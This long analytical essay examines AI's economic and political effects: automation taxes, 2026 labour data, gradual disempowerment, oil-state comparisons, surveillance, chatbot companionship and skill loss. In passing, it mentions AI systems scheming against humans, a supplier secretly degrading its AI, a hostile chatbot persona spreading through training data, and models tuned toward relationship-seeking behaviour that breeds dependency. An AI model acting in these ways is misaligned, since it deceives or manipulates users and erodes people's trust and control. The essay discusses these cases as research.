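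Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see some value in basic income, which they say would raise living standards and soften the losses while other policies took effect. But they find that an unconditional payment does not change a firm's reason to automate. They add that higher profits could attract new firms, and in the model, having more firms increases excessive automation.

Whether an automation tax benefits firms as well as workers depends on who gets the revenue. Each firm in the example would pay 9.8, which would cut its profit from 16.1 to 6.3. If the government returned the money to the firms in equal shares, each would end up with 16.1, compared with 12.2 without the tax. The paper proposes spending it on displaced workers instead. They would spend about half of it on the sector's products, leaving each firm with a profit of about 11, less than without the tax. Owners would then have a reason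 to oppose the tax, even though excessive automation hurts them in the model.

A government would also have to count automated tasks. The paper suggests using payroll records, company reports and audits of what firms buy. These might work for a bank that replaces its call centre, but a new company that used AI from the start would have no earlier workforce to compare with. If only one country introduced the tax, firms might move their automated work abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those in carbon policy.

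The right tax also depends on how well displaced workers do afterwards. If they typically found better-paid jobs, automation would increase sales, and firms would automate too little, so the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this possible but unlikely, since people who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. But a government that misjudged this could tax automation when it should encourage it.

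### Wages, owners' spending and the rest of the economy

The basic model holds wages fixed. In reality, people who lose their jobs compete for the remaining work and push wages down, which makes workers cheaper relative to AI. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.6, each firm would automate only about 26% of its tasks, but the joint optimum at that wage would be 9%. Lower wages thus reduce automation but don't remove the incentive to automate too much. Firms would have no reason to automate if wages fell almost to the cost of AI, but that would leave the remaining workers with very little more than that cost in pay.

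Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also relax their initial assumption that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. In the example without friction, owners could replace all the lost sales by spending half of their profits there, because half of the 0.7 saved on each task is 0.35. With friction, spending half would not be enough, because the cost of fitting AI into the firm uses up part of the saving. The five firms would still automate 58% of tasks, only five percentage points less than before. Owners of a supermarket chain are unlikely to spend half of its profits on groceries, so the original assumption is reasonable for many single sectors.

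It is much less reasonable for a whole economy. When a firm automates a task in the example, it pays 0.3 to an AI company and keeps up to 0.7. The AI company pays engineers, chip makers and electricity suppliers. The firm's owner may buy a house, invest in another business or leave the money in the bank. Spending that supermarkets lose can therefore reappear in construction or electronics. Demand falls across the economy only if the people and firms who receive the money spend and invest less of it than the dismissed workers would have spent.

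Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the danger, because dismissed workers also spend less on everything else. But owners and AI companies also spend more in other sectors. Adding sectors to the model could therefore make the problem larger or smaller, and they don't prove their view that every extension points towards a larger problem. Flight's objection about demand is strongest here, although he too must assume that firms will find enough worth investing in.

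The basic version of the model also overstates workers' losses by measuring them in money, because prices fall too. Each firm produces the same amount of goods however many people it employs, so when spending falls, firms still sell all their goods, but at a lower price. If the product in the example sold for 1.10 before automation, it would sell for about 0.88 once every firm had automated 63% of its tasks. Workers' income drops by 44% in the same case, so cheaper goods would offset only part of the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a similar point for AI that produces more than the workers it replaces.

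Their model predicts that mass layoffs will coincide with falling profits in the industries that automate most, which researchers could check. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so this combination would be hard to explain without a loss of demand. They acknowledge that too few workers have been displaced so far for the effect to show, and describe the trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis under way. The Bank of America analysts saw profits rising relative to wages, which is bad for workers but does not match the prediction. Late in 2026 the wider economy also showed little sign of weak demand. In early December, economists at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates, as central banks do when worried about inflation.

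### Is displacement outpacing new work?

Both the scenario and the model depend on workers losing income faster than new work replaces it. Autor and colleagues saw tentative signs of this well before the current AI systems. Some of the most striking evidence about AI itself comes from individual companies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

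Such statements are weak evidence about causes. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic would probably rather attribute its layoffs to AI, and Lichtenberg reads the weak job growth of recent years as a sign that many companies think they overhired. Any single company is also a small part of the American labour market, where employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million in October 2026, according to EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). There were 324,000 fewer layoffs that month than a year earlier, which is not what we would expect if most companies had followed Block.

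The newest figures are more mixed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Employment had grown by about 86,000 a month from January to October, before revisions took 78,000 off the total for September and October. That was well above the 2025 average of 9,700 a month, but only about half the rate of 2023 and 2024.

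Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4%, partly because fewer people were looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by about a million over the year. Economists cite retirement and tighter immigration as likely reasons. Some think the United States has so few new workers that it could keep unemployment steady while adding almost no jobs. A low unemployment rate is therefore weaker evidence of strong demand for labour than it was a few years ago. The current rate is still far below the 10.2% in Citrini's scenario.

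Weak pay growth gives some support to the pessimists. Average hourly earnings rose by 3% in the year to November, the slowest rate in nearly six years. This could mean that employers need workers less, but AI is only one possible cause, along with high energy prices and interest rates.

AI could also do damage by slowing hiring rather than causing layoffs. A company that needs fewer junior analysts can stop recruiting them, which does not show up in layoff figures. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite 2025 work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen for early signs that AI is disproportionately affecting entry-level workers. The Los Angeles Times article describes a "low-fire, low-hire" market, in which people with jobs are fairly secure and newcomers struggle to find one. But slow hiring hurts newcomers whatever its cause, and the national totals do not separate junior jobs from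 senior ones, so they cannot show whether AI is affecting young workers.

Finance shows how hard these figures are to interpret. Banks and insurers advertised many more jobs in October, yet employment in financial activities has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026). Firms may be replacing clerks with software and looking for people with other skills, or they may be recovering from a slow year.

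AI has meanwhile created manual work. Between January and October 2026, construction companies added 95,000 jobs and factories added 101,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Economists attribute part of this growth to data centres. In October, companies were spending money on building data centres at a record rate of $105 billion a year, nearly double the rate a year earlier. But running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one, so many of these jobs will last only as long as companies keep building.

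## Would governments still serve people whose work they no longer need?

An automation tax or a payment to displaced workers helps only if a government adopts and keeps it. Many people expect rich democracies to do so because they already pay for pensions, schools and hospitals, but several recent writers on AI are less confident. They argue that governments became generous partly because they needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that they might not stay generous if that need ends.

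If AI systems did most of the work, produced most of the taxable income and guarded the borders, governments would still face elections and moral objections. The dispute is largely about how far these pressures alone could keep governments serving their people.

### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive partly because rulers relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service. For example, a state that competes with its neighbours needs literate workers, so it has a reason to build schools. But states that need their people don't necessarily act out of kindness, and the paper also cites the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who found that governments often expanded public schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience.

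Taxes create a similar dependence. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on work, as a share of national income:

maximum labour tax revenue / national income = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable earnings shrink when taxes on them rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share is 40%, the maximum is about 46% of national income. If capital's share is 90%, the maximum is less than 10%, and the government has to raise most of its money elsewhere.

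Mass armies gave ordinary men something to bargain with, since a government that conscripts millions needs them to obey. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain's Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women. The older rules would have left many soldiers without a vote. But Hitler and Stalin also raised enormous armies, and neither allowed free elections. And New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Mass armies can therefore help explain the timing of some reforms, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient for extending the vote.

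Acemoglu and the economist James Robinson offer a broader theory, in which elites accept democracy when refusing it would be worse for them. Landowners have a lot to lose, because voters can divide an estate among the peasants who farm it. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefit from public schools, since they later hire the pupils. Refusing reform is also riskier in an industrial economy, because crowds gather easily in cities and a strike in one industry can stop several others.

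Suppose pensions and the vote would cost the owners 10 a year, while refusing would lead to strikes and riots that cost them 15, so they concede. If machines do the work, a strike costs them nothing, and if machines also police the streets, a riot might cost them only 3. The owners would then refuse. They might also have more to fear from voters, because people without wages would have little to lose by demanding a large share of the owners' wealth.

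### Is democracy a recent exception?

States have existed for about 5,000 years, and until about two centuries ago nearly all of them were dictatorships. The spread of democracy since then is too recent to show that it will last. Democracy in ancient Greece lasted about as long before it disappeared. Witch-hunting spread across Europe in the sixteenth century and had almost ended by the early eighteenth. But Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer, so the age of a trend is a poor guide to its future. This history is more worrying if democracy spread because of industrial conditions that automation would remove.

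The political scientist David Stasavage argues that government by consent is older than the modern era. In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), an interview about his book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, he says that early democracy emerged independently in many different societies, including the Huron in North America. This makes democracy look less like a historical accident. The worry that it depends on rulers needing their people remains, because Stasavage's book connects early democracy with weak rulers who had no bureaucracy and needed their people's cooperation. Where rulers could collect taxes without consulting anyone, councils tended to lose influence.

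Another explanation is that political systems spread when the countries that have them are powerful. Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* observes that democracy spread among Greek cities when Athens was powerful, and oligarchy when Sparta was. Communism spread with Soviet power in the early Cold War, and democracy spread when the United States and Western Europe gained the advantage. If this is the main cause, the future of democracy depends more on which countries lead in AI than on whether people have jobs. The two explanations are compatible, however. Democracies may have been powerful partly because they made good use of educated workers, and AI could reduce that advantage.

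### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from the state to the economy and culture. At present, they say, all three give people roughly what they want. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because all three need human labour and thought to function. AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing that labour and thought. It could also pursue whatever a system already rewards, including things that harm people, more effectively than people do. Losses of influence in one system would then spread to the others until humans could no longer affect what happens to them. This could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked.

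Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers have received about 60% of national income for most of the past century. A shop sells coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most of them can pay because they work. As AI replaces workers, less money reaches ordinary consumers, and producers have less reason to make what those consumers want.

People could lose influence without becoming poorer, because their share of total spending can shrink even while they buy more. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy, or because suppliers stop maintaining services that only humans use.

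It is less clear who would do the rest of the spending. Under current law, AI systems are property, so the money they earn belongs to people or companies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some systems might in effect own themselves, and that humans could not supervise decisions made so quickly and on such a scale. Without these claims, their economic argument supports only the conclusion that a few owners would control the world, which would be bad for everyone else but would not mean that humanity had lost control.

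Culture depends on people to carry its beliefs and customs, so a belief that badly harms its followers tends to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost disappeared. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea could keep spreading however much it hurt people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, and Sydney spread because people found it entertaining, so the example shows only the beginning of the process Kulveit and colleagues fear.

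States need people to carry out orders as well as to pay taxes. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on some 70,000 demonstrators, and the East German government fell within weeks. Officials and judges also use discretion when a rule would lead to a cruel result. An automated police force might carry out every order, and an automated bureaucracy might apply laws too complex for citizens to understand. Voters could still choose a government, but its ministers might rely on AI systems to draft laws, explain them and check whether they worked.

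### Why might nobody stop it?

The first people to hand decisions to AI may benefit. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, describes a financial firm whose AI trades better than its rivals' human traders, and a politician who wins elections with AI advice. Competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has the legal right to overrule the AI, but doing so causes the company serious financial harm.

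People usually rely on one part of society to correct another, as when a government regulates an industry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence one part has on another can also do harm. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to sway legislators and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise spend money to weaken the rules that limit them, then use the extra money they earn to weaken the rules further.

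Solving one problem can also create another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it, and officials could threaten to withhold the money. If voters respond by giving themselves more direct power over the state, whoever shapes public opinion gains more influence over its decisions.

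After industrialisation, governments corrected many of the harms that markets had caused, which is evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They can answer that governments still needed workers at the time. Much of their case therefore depends on a historical judgment that the need for workers did more than voting to keep governments responsive, for which they offer examples but no measurement.

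### When owners no longer need workers

Carvalho expects that rivalry with China and the need for growth will push the American government to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them and protect their secrets. With cheap finance and few rules, these companies could buy firms in many other industries, a result he calls an "AI black hole".

AI companies could also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. For example, an accounting company might replace clerks costing $4 million a year with an AI service costing $1 million. Once the clerks had gone and the company had reorganised its work around the software, the supplier could raise the price to $3.5 million, because returning to human clerks would be slow and expensive. Economists call this a hold-up problem. An AI company could also punish a firm, or even a country, by cutting off access or secretly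 supplying a worse version.

All of this assumes that only a few companies can offer the best AI. Carvalho wrote his paper in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had apparently trained cheaply. If anyone can run such models, customers can switch suppliers when one threatens to cut them off. He warns that the profits might then go to companies that build applications on the models, as Google and Facebook profited from an internet that others had built.

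The second danger Carvalho describes is that classes would no longer depend on each other, and cheap AI would not prevent it. A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants, but he needed them to grow his food, and he also needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. Carvalho imagines a modern family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays workers and taxes, and buys what it wants. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots, which would grow its food and build its houses. The family would need neither employees nor customers, and the government would have few transactions to tax. It would also have no material reason to support a basic income or public schools.

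Such a family might still care about other people. Carvalho doubts this would be enough, because elites who rarely met anyone else would lose the shared identity that sympathy depends on. But indifference alone would not ruin everyone else, because people the owners ignored could farm and trade among themselves, as in Restrepo's zone without AI. They would be in much greater danger if the owners wanted their land.

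For this reason, Carvalho's comparison with colonised peoples is more disturbing than the one with weavers. He suggests that earlier automation may be a poor guide and that the closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. Settlers in North America and Australia often wanted land more than the inhabitants' labour. Colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their families and suppressed religious and political practices, which left many communities unable to continue their old way of life or prosper in the new one. Carvalho uses the comparison mainly to show how human skills could collapse, but it also shows how people fare when a stronger group wants their resources and has little use for their labour.

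The comparison is limited because colonial governments did much of this damage deliberately, to people whom they usually denied the vote. Today's citizens already belong to the states that would have to dispossess them, and the owners of AI would be their fellow citizens. Kulveit and colleagues make a milder version of the comparison about culture, noting that many indigenous artists in North America now have better tools and larger audiences than ever, yet their cultures have little influence on the states around them.

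### Is AI like oil?

A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its people's work. Rudolf Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that labour-replacing AI would reduce society's incentives to care about people and entrench those who already have power. Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* named the problem and compared it to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to do worse for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. Laine and Drago later developed the idea into a series of essays.

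The best-known evidence for a political oil curse comes from the political scientist Michael Ross. In 2001 he compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He proposed that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces, and that it lets economies grow without the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

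Comparisons between countries can mislead, because oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was not a democracy before it found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from as far back as 1800. It found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in some tests they became more democratic.

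Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the curse began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profits, so oil could not free governments from depending on their citizens. Once governments took control of the industry, oil made dictatorships less likely to become democratic. If they are right, there is much stronger evidence that oil income helps existing autocrats stay in power than that it destroys established democracies.

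Norway already had universal suffrage and a capable civil service when companies found large oil fields there in 1969, and it has remained a democracy while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. However, most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and the government needs them to. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large oil income, but not that it could still do so if its people's work were worth nothing.

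The comparison with oil is also a weak basis for predicting poverty. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs, even though oil and gas supply most of the state's income and foreigners do much of the work. These citizens are rich but have limited power over their rulers, which is close to relative disempowerment. The foreign workers often live much worse, even though these states need them. Being needed for work therefore doesn't guarantee good treatment, and citizens can receive benefits even when the state doesn't depend on their labour.

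AI differs from oil in ways that could make the problem better or worse. An oil field keeps its value for decades with modest investment, whereas an AI company may have to spend heavily every year to stay ahead of competitors, so it cannot simply collect rent. But oil states still depend on human officials to run ministries and human soldiers to patrol streets, while a state with sufficiently advanced AI might not.

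### Surveillance and lasting dictatorship

An autocrat who doesn't need people's work still has to prevent them from revolting. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether facial-recognition software helps governments do this. The researchers combined data on unrest across China since the early 2010s with government contract records to see what local authorities bought after protests. Something else, such as a local economic crisis, might raise both unrest and police spending, so they also used changes in unrest that resulted from the weather. People are more likely to gather on a dry day, and the weather is unlikely to affect police budgets directly.

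Local unrest led authorities to buy more facial-recognition technology. Afterwards, conditions that usually encourage protest led to less of it in places that had bought more of the technology. Companies that won the contracts developed more new software, including for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Political control and the industry thus strengthened each other. According to Carvalho, a second study by the same researchers found that China exports this technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

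The study is good evidence that AI can strengthen a government that already represses its people. It is weak evidence on whether surveillance would turn a democracy into a dictatorship. The Chinese state also still relied on human police to act on what the cameras recorded. Kulveit and colleagues expect more capable systems to predict unrest and replace many of the police. That would remove both the threat of revolt and the possibility that security forces refuse an order.

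Even so, an enforced dystopia must outlive its founders to become permanent. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), Bryan Caplan points out that totalitarian regimes have rarely fallen to popular revolt. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China relaxed their rule after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. Technology could make such changes rarer, for example by extending leaders' lives or helping them detect disloyalty among possible heirs. A world government would also face no outside pressure. Caplan guesses there is a 5% chance that a worldwide totalitarian state will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. In his account, succession was the weak point of past dictatorships. AGI systems that preserved a ruler's goals exactly, as Assadi thinks possible, could remove that weakness.

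### Pensioners and voters

Governments already support millions of people who do not work. In the United States, poverty among older people fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and research that Carvalho cites attributes the whole improvement to Social Security, the public pension scheme. The American government has promised to spend $79.5 trillion more over the next 75 years than it has arranged to fund, and Social Security and Medicare, which pays for older people's health care, account for 95% of the gap. Carvalho considers this unsustainable but thinks no government could end Social Security without a political crisis. Pensioners have kept their benefits because they vote, even though employers have little use for them.

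The example of pensioners is reassuring but incomplete. Most pensioners worked for decades and feel they earned their pensions, and today's workers accept the cost partly because they expect pensions of their own. If nobody worked, this exchange between generations would end. But almost everyone would then depend on public payments, so people who wanted to keep them would make up a far larger share of voters than pensioners do today.

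A majority is useful only while elections decide who governs. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) concludes from evidence covering 1920 to 2019 that economic development helps sustain democracy, and that democracies in decline have recovered or stabilised more often than they have collapsed. Treisman (2021) reports in *Is democracy in danger?* that the share of countries that are democracies was at or near a record high, and estimates that the risk of breakdown in the United States was extremely low. Boese and colleagues (2021) reached a gloomier result, finding that only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a serious move towards autocracy had begun. The results differ partly because researchers disagree about when a decline has begun, and stricter definitions leave out many mild cases that end well.

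These studies can't settle what would happen after AGI, because the rich democracies they cover all relied on their people's work. They don't show whether wealth protects democracy by itself or only when it comes from educated workers. The oil-rich monarchies suggest that wealth from another source may not be enough. But they were not democracies to begin with, and people may defend a right to vote they already have more fiercely than they demand a new one.

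### Could people live on what they own?

If wages disappeared, people could still live on income from capital. Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, describes the hope that humans will become rentiers who contribute little to the AI economy but live well because they own it. He thinks this is possible, and perhaps close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view, but does not think ownership would be enough to secure it.

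His historical example, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, is the English landed aristocracy. Its members held most of the country's wealth and political power when the industrial revolution began, but lost influence to entrepreneurs who invested in new industries. Crafts's income figures fit this account, since the share going to profits grew mainly at the expense of the share going to land. Owners of capital stay powerful only if they move it into whatever grows fastest. When growth is very rapid, people who invest poorly or leave the decisions to AI systems could quickly fall behind.

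The aristocrats are also a mildly encouraging example, because they lost their dominance over several generations and many families remained rich. A person who lived that comfortably in an AI economy would have little reason to complain about living standards. But unlike them, most people own too little capital to live on, so someone would have to give them more before their wages disappeared. A government could do this by buying shares in AI companies for every citizen, though it would also have to resist later pressure to take the shares back. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, warned in 2018 that humans might become too weak to protect their property rights.

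### Could AI help people keep their influence?

80,000 Hours suggests the problem might solve itself, because advanced AI could help people deal with it if they avoid other disasters. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer might use an AI system to challenge an eviction, and thousands of tenants might use them to coordinate a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with faster institutions. Such help would be most useful if everyone had systems of similar quality, since a landlord with a much better one could still win. People would also have to trust that the companies supplying their delegates had not designed them to serve someone else.

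80,000 Hours lists other reasons for doubt. AI systems that are not scheming against humans might cause serious problems but be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Some people could even accept a loss of control if benevolent systems ran society well or if humanity decided to leave the future to worthy successors. The organisation remains very uncertain how likely each scenario is. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios start by assuming uninterrupted progress in AI as human influence declines. Any long interruption, technical or political, would give people time to notice the decline and organise while employers and governments still needed them.

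Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process. They want governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, much as Norway built its institutions before it found oil. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI rather than where a company runs it. Only final consumers would pay it, so a government that relied on it would still need citizens with money to spend, even if it no longer needed them as workers. But if most of that money came from the government itself, the dependence would be largely circular.

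## Could people willingly accept a diminished life?

People who lost their wages or their influence over the government would probably notice, even if they could do nothing about it. In a desired dystopia, most people would see nothing to complain about, because their standards would have changed as they handed one task after another to AI. They would have done this to make life easier, whereas Bostrom's uploads give up parts of their minds to keep up with competitors.

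### How convenience could lead to dystopia

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people live underground in single rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food and music and lets them talk to each other through screens. They could visit one another but seldom want to. When the Machine begins to fail, the music develops strange noises and the bathwater starts to smell. People complain at first and then get used to it. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more, so nobody can repair it, and the people die when it stops.

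In reality, a diminished life could start with something small. Suppose an office worker who used to ask a colleague for help with spreadsheets now asks a chatbot, which answers faster and spares her some embarrassment. The two also used to chat about their weekends, and the colleague loses those conversations without choosing to. If the whole office does the same, even people who would rather ask a colleague may find that nobody has time for such questions. Each loss is a small externality, and no one has a reason to track the total.

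Companies that profit from attention have a reason to speed this up. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as simulated emotion and claims to have had human experiences. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. One possible reason is that developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where friendliness is most appealing.

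Carvalho imagines an extreme result in which people design their own AI partners and star in films made for them alone. He compares these virtual worlds to the drug in *Brave New World* and expects people to enter them largely by choice. In his scenario, however, they do so partly because they have become so poor, and wanting to forget their poverty doesn't mean they chose it.

### Time alone, births and AI companions

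Some social trends seem to suggest that people could accept a diminished life willingly. According to the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness, Americans spent an average of 285 minutes a day alone in 2003, 309 in 2019 and 333 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The total fertility rate in the US fell from about 2.1 children per woman in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2024, when South Korea's was 0.75.

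In a survey of 2,028 British adults by Kirk and colleagues, 33% had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most of the 33% used general systems such as ChatGPT rather than apps designed for companionship.

AI did not start the other two trends, which were well under way before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Proposed explanations for the rise in time alone include smartphones, home entertainment, remote work, an ageing population and the growing number of people who live by themselves. Many people enjoy time alone, so it is not the same as loneliness. The economists Melissa Kearney, Phillip Levine and Luke Pardue concluded in 2022 that no economic or policy change they examined could explain much of the decline in American births since 2007. They suggested that younger generations have different priorities. Part of the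 decline comes from fewer teenage pregnancies, which few people would call a loss.

AI could still strengthen these trends. Someone who already spends most evenings alone has more use for an artificial companion, and having one gives them less reason to go out.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI companions reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The benefit came mainly from feeling heard. In another study, college students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks had better well-being afterward than students who did not.

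Other trials found no such benefit. In an experiment reported in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students each spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants, but the result was too imprecise to show whether AI had helped or harmed them.

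The British adults in the survey then took part in a longer trial, talking to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer for some participants and colder for others. At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Meanwhile, participants grew more attached, feeling sadder each week when the conversations ended, especially if they had a warm version.

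By the end of the trial, 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm version rather than politics with a cold one. But the warm versions did not make people less lonely or emotionally healthier than the cold ones did. The trial is good evidence that people can come to want a chatbot more without any matching benefit, though it ran for only a month and most participants did not show the pattern.

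People who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier, but this could be because lonely people use them more. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who chose to use it for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less, even allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. But on average, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and participants who spoke to the chatbot did a little better than those who typed, unless they used it heavily. Because everyone used a chatbot, the study cannot show how they would have fared without one.

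*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which covers the longest period, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, and followed up about a year later. Those who used it more for companionship tended to have lower well-being later, apparently because they spent less time with people. But only 439 of them answered the second survey, and users chose for themselves how much to use the app, so other changes in their lives could explain the result.

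The best way to test whether AI displaces human company is to take the AI away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and a control group for one day. About four in five had used AI for social purposes at some point, but 84% used it mainly for practical tasks. Even so, the two-week group became less lonely than the control group and reported more in-person contact. Some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. The two-week group did not spend significantly more or less time working.

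The effect was small, at 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Emotional state and general well-being did not measurably improve, and 42% of those who described their social lives reported little or no change. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment. However, 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this, but participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness.

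The effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how much they used it each day. This could be because AI slowly becomes part of people's routines and displaces more contact over the years, or because early adopters differ from other people.

### Losing skills that machines have surpassed

A society that relied on AI might also lose the ability to manage without it. The third danger Carvalho describes, after concentrated economic power and the end of dependence between classes, is a collapse in human productivity. He thinks the human standard could itself fall, whereas people usually imagine AI catching up with a fixed one.

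His example is AlphaCode, a programming system from Google DeepMind. The original version matched the median participant in coding competitions, and its successor beat 85% of participants. A student who hears about this may decide that learning to code is no longer worth the effort. If many students decide the same, the next group of programmers will be weaker, and the same software might beat 95% of them without having improved. Firms then have more reason to use it, which discourages later students further.

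Other effects could strengthen this loop. Skills build on one another, so a researcher who never did technical work may later struggle to supervise it. People also learn from their classmates and colleagues, so when some stop learning, the rest learn less. And in a neighbourhood where many adults have lost their jobs, children see fewer examples of the patience and punctuality that work requires.

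Carvalho thinks the closest precedent may be the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. He also cites the decline of literacy in Europe after the fall of the Western Roman Empire. But literacy fell as the schools and offices that needed it disappeared, whereas AI would take over skills in a working economy. People also don't always give up a skill when machines surpass them. Board game players, for example, have improved by studying programs that beat them. But most of them play for pleasure or prestige, so they show only that people can keep learning, not that they would if no employer paid for it.

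Direct evidence of lost skill covers much shorter periods. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version designed to protect learning, and others had no AI. The ordinary chatbot improved practice results by 48% and the protective version by 127%, according to the abstract of an early draft reproduced in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. When the students later worked without help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, a gap that the protective version largely prevented.

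The students probably failed to learn a skill rather than losing one. The experiment does not show how they did a year later. The result for the protective version suggests that the software's design matters a lot.

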